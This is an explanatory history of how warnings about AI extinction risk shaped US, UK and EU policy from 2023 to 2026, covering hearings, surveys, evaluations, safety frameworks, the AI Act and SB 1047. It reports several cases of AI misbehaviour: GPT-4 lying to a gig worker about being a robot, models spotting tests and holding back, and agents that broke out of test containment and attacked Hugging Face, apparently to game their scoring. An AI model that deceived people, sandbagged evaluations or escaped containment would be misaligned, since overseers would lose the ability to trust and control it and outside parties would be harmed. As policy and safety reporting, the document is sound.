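On 1 May the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Yann LeCun for the work on neural networks that underlies systems like GPT-4. He said he had left so he could speak about the dangers of AI without considering how his words would affect the company. He had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer did. Hinton had not signed the pause letter because he thought people in China would continue even if Americans stopped. He called for more research on controlling AI systems but proposed no particular rule. People took his warning seriously mainly because he had little to gain from it and had changed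 his mind in public.

Three days later Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House. She told them they had a legal as well as a moral responsibility for the safety of their products. The administration announced $140 million for new research institutes and a public test of the companies' models, but imposed no requirements on the companies.

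On 16 May a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, chaired by Richard Blumenthal with Josh Hawley as its senior Republican, heard three witnesses who wanted different things.

- Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a new agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability and could withdraw the licence. He also wanted safety standards and independent audits.
- Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI critic from New York University, asked for a safety review before wide release, similar to the one for new medicines, and for an agency to monitor products afterwards.
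- Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, opposed a new agency. She argued for "precision regulation", under which the law would set rules for risky uses of AI and leave the underlying technology alone.

Senators had trouble with the idea of extinction even when it was stated directly. Blumenthal read out Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and Altman answered about jobs. When Marcus pointed out that Altman had not said what his worst fear was, Altman still didn't mention extinction, but said that the industry could do significant harm to the world and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong".

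### One sentence about extinction

In Britain the government's language changed faster. On 24 May the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Amodei (by then the chief executive of Anthropic) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Their joint statement listed the risks they had discussed, from disinformation and national security to "existential threats". Eight weeks earlier, a government white paper had proposed leaving AI to existing regulators, with no new law. In June Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety.

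The three executives themselves signed the next warning, a single sentence published on 30 May by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio and Russell among the signatories, with executives from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed.

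The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* explains that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short text was meant to make this easier. A companion announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed the hope of moving the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of ideas that people can discuss in politics without seeming eccentric. The pause letter had called for a specific measure, and many people who shared its concern refused to sign because they disagreed with the remedy. The new statement contained no remedy, so Hinton could sign it alongside the heads of companies that were training larger models, and a government could endorse it without having to act.

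In her State of the Union address to the European Parliament on 13 September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that hundreds of experts had warned Europe about AI, and she read out their one-sentence warning of extinction in full. Less than six months earlier, in March, a less soberly worded prediction that AI would kill everyone had drawn laughter in the White House briefing room. Von der Leyen also proposed an international panel of scientists, modelled on the one for climate change. The AI Act, which her Commission had proposed in 2021 and which was then in its final negotiations, mostly regulated AI by its use, in areas such as hiring and policing.

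### The July hearing

Blumenthal's subcommittee returned to the subject on 25 July, with Amodei, Bengio and Russell as witnesses. Amodei gave the most concrete evidence. Anthropic had spent months working with biosecurity specialists to test whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. They found that the models could fill in some of the steps missing from textbooks and search engines, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei expected that models might fill in all of them within two or three years. He asked for protection of the supply chain for advanced chips, mandatory testing and auditing of new models, and money for the science of measuring them. He was extrapolating from his company's unpublished work, so senators could not check his forecast. It was still far easier to legislate about than extinction, because he had specified a kind of weapon, a time frame and a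 way to test models for the danger.

Bengio told the senators that he used to expect human-level AI in decades or centuries and now thought it could be a few years to a couple of decades away. He asked for national and international rules and for public research into countermeasures. Russell wanted a regulator that could remove offending products from the market. He also wanted outright bans, for instance on systems that copy themselves or break into other computers. He argued that developers who could not guarantee compliance should have to keep working until they could.

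In September Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for a bill that would create an independent body to license developers of the most advanced models, as Altman had proposed in testimony four months earlier. Congress never adopted the framework.

### "Half of AI researchers"

Many people came across the warnings that spring through a statistic. On 24 March Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, two critics of the technology industry, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote in the New York Times that over 700 academics and researchers had answered a survey about AI risk. According to the essay, half of them put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment at 10% or more. A month later Tegmark wrote in Time that half of AI researchers give AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. He left out the number of respondents and the alternative of disempowerment.

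The source is AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them replied. A random subset received this question:

- How likely did they think it was that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would wipe out humanity, or leave it powerless in a way that was about as bad and as lasting?

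The median answer was 10%. According to Upcarta's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, 162 people answered the question, and 81 of them gave 10% or more. So the figure is accurate for those 162 people, and the newspaper's "over 700" is the number who took the survey as a whole.

A different random subset answered a broader question, about future AI advances causing the same outcome by any route. Their median was 5%, lower than the median for the question about losing control, even though losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. AI Impacts suggested that the gap may be noise, because the groups were small and contained different people, or that a specific story may have felt more probable than a general one. Harris and Tegmark had quoted the higher of the two results.

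Upcarta divided 162 by 4,271 and concluded that the response rate was 4%. That calculation counts people who never saw the question as if they had refused to answer it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the survey software assigns most questions at random to a fraction of the respondents so that the survey can include more questions, and that in 2023 an average of 96% of those who saw a question answered it. A random sample of 162 people is small but fair. If exactly half of the sample gives a certain answer, the share among all potential respondents is probably between 42% and 58%.

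The survey also contains better support for the claim than the question Harris and Tegmark used. All respondents were supposed to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task, and 48% of them gave at least 10% to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". A quarter gave it zero, and the median was again 5%. Harris and Tegmark could fairly have said that nearly half of the researchers who replied see at least a 10% chance of something as bad as extinction. Rewording the claim would not fix the survey's low response rate, though, as 83% of the people contacted did not reply.

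Researchers worried about AI risk do not seem to have dominated the replies to the AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts kept its invitation vague and offered payment, and in 2023 respondents who had given the subject little or no thought had the same 5% median as everyone else. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard audience that had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, whose median answer to a nearly identical question fell between 40% and 60%. If people with a special interest had flooded the AI Impacts survey, its results would probably have been closer to that range.

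The later editions asked mostly the same questions of more people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the October 2023 survey of 2,778 respondents from six publication venues. Of these, 1,321 were asked the broad question about extinction or disempowerment, and their answers again had a median of 5%, with a mean of 16.2%. The next edition had 1,580 respondents, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. A Czech report, Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18% from 1,489 answers, and notes that only about a tenth of the people contacted had replied.

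The median doubled while the mean barely moved. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest number of them moving from 5% to 10% can double the median. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 but had collected the answers in December 2024, before most of the systems that alarmed people in 2026 existed. In a more recent survey about policy, more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

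In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that a quarter of researchers in the December 2024 answers put the risk at 1% or below and a quarter put it at 25% or above. He concludes that there is no consensus for a layperson to defer to. AI Impacts calls its own numbers rough guesses, but says they refute the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried. That is enough reason for an official to look into the matter, though the surveys don't establish how large the risk is.

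### What the polls asked

Pollsters were also asking the public about AI, and the results depended heavily on the wording. The Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61% of Americans believed that AI "threatens humanity's future", a phrase from the headline of a Reuters report on a Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023. The report itself said that AI *could* threaten civilisation, which is much easier to agree with.

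In April, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would cause the end of the human race on Earth, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Rethink Priorities, a research group linked to effective altruism, asked respondents to choose the most likely cause of human extinction from a list. About 4% chose AI, far fewer than chose nuclear war or climate change. A person can be concerned about AI when a pollster raises it and still rank it below other dangers.

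The Pew Research Center asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In August 2023, 52% were more concerned than excited, up from 38% in December 2022. Pew used the same wording both times, so this is the best evidence that opinion changed during the months of the warnings. It can't separate the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT, which millions of people had tried between the two surveys.

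### Present harms and the distraction objection

The pause letter's first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who became the letter's best-known critics. The paper argued that language models stitch together plausible text without understanding it, and that building ever larger ones harms society and the environment. On 31 March 2023 the four replied that the letter had used their work to support fears they did not share.

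The four argued that the harms they cared about were already happening, to workers who label data for low pay, to people whose writing and art companies took without permission, and to the targets of synthetic media. Each of these harms has identifiable victims and an identifiable company behind it. They also argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" that escape human control moves the blame from the company to the machine. If people think a system is dangerous because of what it may decide to do, they stop asking who chose to build it, on what data and for whose profit. The four wanted companies to document their training data, disclose when content is synthetic, and be accountable for what their products do.

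The Future of Life Institute answered that it was also concerned about discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of power, and that the two kinds of concern were "not mutually exclusive". Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, made a similar point in his organisation's press release. The concerns are compatible, and some remedies address both. An audit, for example, can check a system for bias and for whether it helps with weapons. But this does not answer the critics' point about blame, though by 2026 plaintiffs were using predictions of catastrophe to hold companies responsible, roughly the reverse of what the critics had feared.

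In three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether alarming predictions about AI crowd out other worries. They published the results in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025. They randomly assigned people to read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate harms or about its benefits, and then asked how concerned they were about each kind of risk. Headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. In every condition, participants worried considerably more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

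These are large experiments with a clear result, and they count strongly against the claim that ordinary readers are distracted. But a respondent can report a lot of worry about two things at once, while Senate committees have limited hearing days and newspapers have limited front-page space. The critics who complained to Politico about the fellows in Congress were talking about that kind of attention, which Hoes and Gilardi did not measure. The May and July hearings suggest a mixed answer, since senators spent much of both on copyright, elections and jobs.

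### LeCun's case against the danger

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had the same credentials as Hinton and Bengio but rejected their conclusion. He thought people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. In his view, humans have that wish because they evolved as social animals with hierarchies, and a machine will have it only if someone builds it in. He also considered language models a poor route to human-level intelligence, because they lack a working model of the physical world and can't plan. He argued that the systems that eventually replace them will have objectives and guardrails that engineers design and improve through testing, the way they made jet engines reliable. He compared regulating the dangers of superintelligence in 2023 to regulating jet airliners in 1925, when nobody knew how one would work.

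Bostrom's argument about intermediate aims does not assume that AI systems wish to dominate, so Bengio and Russell could accept LeCun's account of human evolution and still be worried. For example, according to Smartmania, investigators found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 did so mainly to learn how their test was scored and outwit it. LeCun's comparison with jet engines is harder to answer because it concerns timing. If dangerous systems arrive gradually, engineers can learn from small accidents, as the aviation industry did. Bengio replied that laws and treaties take many years to make, and that nobody could promise him dangerous systems would take longer to arrive.

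Bengio and LeCun debated in Toronto in June 2023, with Tegmark on Bengio's side and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell on LeCun's. At the start, about two-thirds of the audience agreed that AI research poses an existential threat. By the end, a few per cent had changed their minds in LeCun's favour.

### Who gains from a licence

The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked in its headline whether the extinction statement was a marketing ploy. Saying that a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful, which is good advertising. Raji made the more serious charge, that licensing would entrench the richest firms. Lawyers, audits and security are largely fixed costs, and a start-up or a group of volunteers releasing free models can't pay them. Senator Dick Durbin said at the May hearing that he couldn't recall large companies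 pleading with senators to regulate them.

In June 2023, Marc Andreessen, an investor in AI start-ups, described the alliance with an old comparison to Prohibition, when Baptists campaigned against alcohol on principle and bootleggers profited from the ban. The comparison is effective because it applies even if Bengio and Hinton were entirely sincere, since they could still help Altman gain a protected market. Andreessen also had a financial interest, since strict rules would have made his firm's investments worth less.

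Altman replied that the rules should apply to companies like OpenAI and Google and exempt small firms and open-source projects below the threshold. A high threshold would address the complaint about start-ups until they grow or the cost of training a powerful model falls. The theory also fits the pause letter badly, because a pause would have hurt OpenAI most. It fits some signatories better, such as Musk, who had registered a new AI company that same month and whom a six-month halt for the leader would have helped to catch up.

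OpenAI's conduct in Brussels is more informative than speculation about motives. Time reported in June that the company had lobbied EU officials in 2022 to keep general-purpose systems like its own out of the AI Act's high-risk category, which carried the strictest duties. In May, eight days after asking the Senate for a licensing agency, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the Act. He withdrew the remark two days later.

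## How the warnings became rules, July 2023 to 2024

While the EU negotiated its AI Act, the Biden administration looked for ways to act without Congress and started by asking AI companies for promises. Within thirteen months, governments had produced five measures aimed at frontier AI, though only the last could cost a company serious money.

| Instrument | Who had to act | What it required | Sanction |
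|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary commitments, July 2023 | Seven companies, fifteen by September | Test models before release, share information about risks, protect models from theft | None of its own |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Developers of the largest models and owners of the largest computing clusters | Report plans, security measures and test results to the government | Modest penalties under the Defense Production Act for wilful refusal |
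| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Cooperate on identifying risks | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Sixteen companies | Publish a safety framework and, in the extreme, stop | None |
| EU AI Act, in force August 2024 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

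### Promises at the White House

The first seven companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their promises included security testing before release and investment in cybersecurity, according to the privacy group EPIC's notice *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). The testing was to cover biological and cyber risks, among others. The law firm WilmerHale observed in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) that many AI companies already tested their models this way, so the promise required little change from them. Where the text mentioned particular models, it applied only to new ones more powerful than the best then available, so it did not cover models already released.

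Eight more companies signed the commitments in September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments a "bridge to government action" and said an executive order was coming.

The companies agreed to check, among other things, whether their models could make copies of themselves. That test would have looked out of place in a White House document a year earlier.

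### How a research test reached governments

That item came from an experiment in early 2023. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit founded by the researcher Paul Christiano, test whether the model could gather money and computing power and copy itself to new machines. ARC's testers connected the model to a program that let it run code and break a job into steps. GPT-4 failed at the full task. In one episode that OpenAI published, the model asked a gig worker to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment.

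In May 2023, Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and co-authors including Bengio, Christiano and Dafoe turned such experiments into a general method in *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*. They distinguished what a model can do from what it tends to do, and called tests of the former dangerous-capability evaluations.

1. Choose a harm, such as a break-in to a company's network, and list the abilities an attacker would need.
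2. Build tasks that require those abilities and that a program can score, such as finding a hidden file on a computer with a known flaw.
3. Give the model tools and try hard to get its best performance, if necessary with its safeguards switched off, because determined users will try to remove them.
4. Compare the score with a baseline, such as an earlier model or a person with a search engine, and with a level fixed in advance at which somebody has to act.

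Two people who disagree about superintelligence can still agree on whether a model found the file. A success proves that the model has the ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers gave it poor tools or gave up too soon. The model may also have recognised the test and held back, which is the fifth step of Bostrom's argument.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. It covered subjects from civil rights to immigration, but its most novel provisions concerned what it called dual-use foundation models. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples are making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological,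 radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks; and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

Loss of control, which the White House had left to researchers in 2016, was now part of a legal definition. A model met that definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from reaching the dangerous capabilities.

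The order told the Secretary of Commerce to require three kinds of report from developers of these models, including companies that only intended to build one. They had to disclose their training plans and how they protected the training process, who held the finished model's parameters and how they guarded them, and how the model performed in red-team tests. Until the government issued its own testing guidance, the red-team report had to include any results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over events and "self-replication or propagation". Self-replication, which ARC's experiment had tested for, had become part of a federal reporting requirement within eight months.

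However, the order asked for the results of testing "that the company has conducted", so a developer that had not run a test had nothing to report. The government also could not block a release after reading alarming results. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets a president demand information from industry for national defence. Commerce proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finished it, and President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes.

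### Counting operations

The order's definition depended on what a model could do, which nobody knows until the model is trained. A duty to report training plans has to apply before then, so the order used a compute threshold as a stand-in. Until the Commerce Department wrote a better definition, the reporting duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and to computing clusters above a certain size.

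A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or multiplication of the kind computers use for decimal numbers. Training computation depends mainly on how many parameters a model has and how many tokens, or fragments of text, it learns from. For each token the computer multiplies by each parameter and adds up the results, which takes about two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. So

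training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with a trillion parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.67 × 10^13, or about 10^26, operations. The EU set its threshold at 10^25, a tenth as high. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, falls between the two, at 3.8 × 10^25 operations for 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens. Many newer designs use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count toward the total number of operations. A trillion-parameter model that uses a tenth of its parameters at a time could therefore train on ten times as much text before reaching a given threshold.

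A company has to budget for computation, so it knows how much it will use before training starts. Outsiders can check the amount roughly from the number of chips and how long they ran. The order's threshold for clusters was 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size running at its theoretical maximum would reach 10^26 operations, the American threshold for models, in just under twelve days. Reaching that threshold is also expensive, so few small developers would have to report. In October 2023 perhaps no model exceeded it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training computation, estimated GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations.

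The amount of computation used to train a model does not directly measure how dangerous it is. A small model trained on genetic sequences could be more useful for designing a pathogen than a large one that writes advertising copy. The order therefore set a threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than the general one, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Progress in training methods is harder to address. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, a company could match a 10^26 model with 10^25 operations after about 27 months. Developers can also train a small model on a large one's answers, or let a model work longer on each question after training, and the formula captures little of the improvement from either method.

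Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that thresholds of this kind were short-sighted and would probably fail to reduce risk. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, of the governance field that grew up around GovAI, defended them as a low-effort first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. Both positions are reasonable, because Hooker's evidence counts against relying on a fixed number alone, which Heim and Koessler didn't propose. The EU's version is closer to a filter. A model that passes 10^25 is presumed to pose systemic risk, but the company can contest this. The European Commission can also designate a model that falls below the line.

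### Bletchley and the safety institutes

Two days after Biden signed the order, Sunak opened his summit at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had broken codes. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The declaration also mentioned "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", language that only a small research field had used a few years earlier. It required nothing specific of its signatories. It mainly helped later negotiators, who no longer had to argue over whether the subject belonged in diplomacy.

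The more lasting result was a new kind of agency. Britain turned a task force it had set up that spring into the AI Safety Institute, and Vice President Harris announced an American institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Japan set up its own in February 2024. On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, reached a nonbinding agreement with leading companies that governments should help test new models before and after release.

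The institutes hired people from the field that had produced the tests. Christiano became head of AI safety at the American institute in April 2024, and Jade Leung, who had worked at GovAI and OpenAI, became chief technology officer of the British one. Getting access to models was harder than hiring. Politico reported in April that the British institute still couldn't examine most leading companies' models before release. In May the institute published results for five unnamed models, all of which gave harmful answers when testers used simple tricks to get round their safeguards.

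Anthropic and OpenAI signed access agreements with the American institute in August 2024. By December the two institutes, both of which have since dropped the word "safety" from their names, had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. On a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges, o1 solved 45% and the best earlier model solved 35%. In less than two years, dangerous-capability evaluations had gone from a nonprofit's improvised experiment to routine government work. But government testers needed the company's consent, and if they found a worrying result, they could only publish it.

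### The spread of safety frameworks

A test result is of little use unless someone has decided beforehand how to respond to it. Safety frameworks were meant to settle that response. They are published company policies that tie stated model capabilities to required safeguards. ARC's evaluation team, which soon became a separate organisation called METR, developed the idea with Anthropic. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023.

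Anthropic based its "AI Safety Levels" on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle germs. It placed its existing models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with tools like search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of acting autonomously. The company promised to test for these abilities each time it increased effective computation fourfold during training. If a model reached level 3, Anthropic would have to meet stricter standards for security and deployment, and pause if it could not. The policy did not yet define level 4.

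This offered a way round the deadlock over the pause letter. Someone who thought dangerous models were decades away could accept a promise to stop when one arrived, since he wouldn't expect it to restrict development until then. Critics on both sides objected that the company chose the warning signs, ran the tests, judged the results and could rewrite the policy. Those who wanted a pause also objected that the scheme assumed scaling should continue until someone proved it dangerous.

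The British government helped make one company's policy an expectation for all leading AI companies. Before the Bletchley summit, it asked them to publish their safety practices, and its accompanying guide listed "responsible capability scaling" first. OpenAI released its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Google DeepMind published a framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the next summit opened in Seoul.

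At Seoul, sixteen companies, including Samsung, the Emirati firm G42 and China's Zhipu, promised to publish their own frameworks before a summit in France the following February. Each would define thresholds at which a risk became "intolerable" and explain how it would stay below them. If no safeguard was good enough, the company would not develop or deploy the model. As written, this is the strongest promise in the table, and it partly addresses the racing problem because competitors made it together. But each company set its own thresholds, and no outsider could enforce them. METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks by March 2025, a few of which had not signed at Seoul, so several signatories missed the deadline.

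The frameworks gained legal weight in Europe. The AI Act states its duties for advanced models in a few lines and leaves the detail to a Code of Practice. Drafting began on 30 September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, according to Agence Europe's *EU AI Office launches work on its code of practice*. Independent experts wrote the drafts, and Bengio chaired the group on technical ways of reducing risk. *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), from the Arabic-language news site Arab 48, describes the finished Code of 10 July 2025 as a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet their legal duties. Its safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models.

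Under that chapter, a company writes a safety framework, gives it to the regulator and follows it. The framework must cover loss of control as well as weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Arab 48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Meta had signed at Seoul but refused to sign the Code, and xAI accepted only the safety chapter. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act by other means. In less than two years, safety frameworks had gone from a voluntary practice at Anthropic to the standard way to comply with the Act.

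### A standing report from scientists

Governments at Bletchley also asked Bengio to lead a report on what scientists know about the risks of advanced AI. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit, and the first full *International AI Safety Report* followed in January 2025, with 96 contributing experts and an advisory panel of members nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. The report is modelled on the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, except that Bengio and his writers control the text, while governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line. This makes the report quicker to produce and more independent, but it also means that governments haven't agreed to its findings.

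Unlike an open letter, the report comes out every year, whether or not anything has gone wrong, and officials can compare each edition with the last. It makes no policy recommendations. The 2025 edition described an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may impose pointless rules, while one that waits for proof may act only after the harm has occurred.

The February 2026 edition, written by more than 100 experts, reports wide disagreement about loss of control. Some experts consider it implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention because the harm would be so severe. The edition concludes that current systems lack the abilities for such an outcome but are improving at some of them, including working unsupervised. It also finds that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which weakens the evaluations that governments had just adopted.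 It does not put a number on the risk, but unlike the surveys of AI researchers, it records what experts could not settle after reviewing the same evidence together.

### What the AI Act requires

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties apply in stages, according to the European Commission. Negotiators added the chapter on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. All providers of these models must produce certain documents, including technical documentation and a summary of training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. They must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from attack. The Act's preamble lists possible systemic risks, including models "making copies of themselves".

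These duties began on 2 August 2025, with extra time for models already on the market, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing and order a company to reduce a risk, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In serious cases it can restrict a model's availability in the EU. The maximum fine for a company with €20 billion in annual turnover would be €600 million. The office is small for this task, and only 40 of its 140 staff work on safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

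A Scientific Panel of 60 experts advises the office. ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) reports that the panel will help with model classification and evaluation methods. According to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*, Bengio is a member, and the panel chose as its chair Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had helped build Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The panel gave researchers who had once written for one another a formal way to advise a regulator that can impose fines.

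### The first use of the enforcement powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably more accurate, because his firm represents AI providers before the regulator. According to Mondaq, one set of requests asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor use. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data. A company that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks the safety rules.

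The AI Office sent separate requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after agents belonging to both companies had broken out of testing environments and attacked outside organisations, including the July intrusion at Hugging Face. Citing Euronews, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the office judged these insufficient. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirms the requests and says that panel members contributed questions. The office asked about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since.

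The dispute is over whether the Act applies at all, a question Euronews raised in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the agents escaped during tests. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules don't cover the testing phase, but said they apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. On that reading, the Commission has to show an effect in Europe, which may be why it asked whether there was one.

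Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports a second theory from unnamed people familiar with the case, that the incidents amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 of the Act gives this some support by requiring providers of systemic-risk models to address risks from "development" as well as from sale and use. But a company can argue that the exemption would mean little if the word "development" overrode it. The reading that prevails will determine how much of the Act applies when a new model's capabilities are least understood, which is when dangerous-capability evaluations take place. The escapes happened during these evaluations.

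According to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, suggested that companies' talk of human extinction might be marketing and added that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

OpenAI and Anthropic sent their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In early December, Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings that month or in January, while a Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings would risk a quarrel with Washington, since Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

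## Industry opposition and the move to the states, 2024 to spring 2026

In February 2024, six months before the EU's AI Act entered into force, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047. The bill went further than anything Washington had tried and would have legally required frontier developers to take care to prevent a catastrophe. Most of the companies opposed the bill, although they had spent the previous year asking for regulation.

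### What SB 1047 required

AGORA, CSET's archive of AI laws, reproduces the text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order, if the computation cost more than $100 million. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The term also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. A prosecutor would therefore not have had to show that the machine had a will of its own, which Samuel had argued against Wiener that machines lack.

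A developer's duties followed the life of the model.

1. Before training, it had to secure the model against theft, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that described its tests and the conditions for a shutdown.
2. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests.
3. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, it could not release the model.
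4. From 2026 it had to hire an independent auditor every year. It also had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training computation, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model whose training computation cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also ask a judge for an injunction.

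### The case for the bill and the case against it

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth organisation Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Musk endorsed it. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen's investment firm opposed it, as did LeCun, Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi. *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an intense lobbying campaign by the technology industry.

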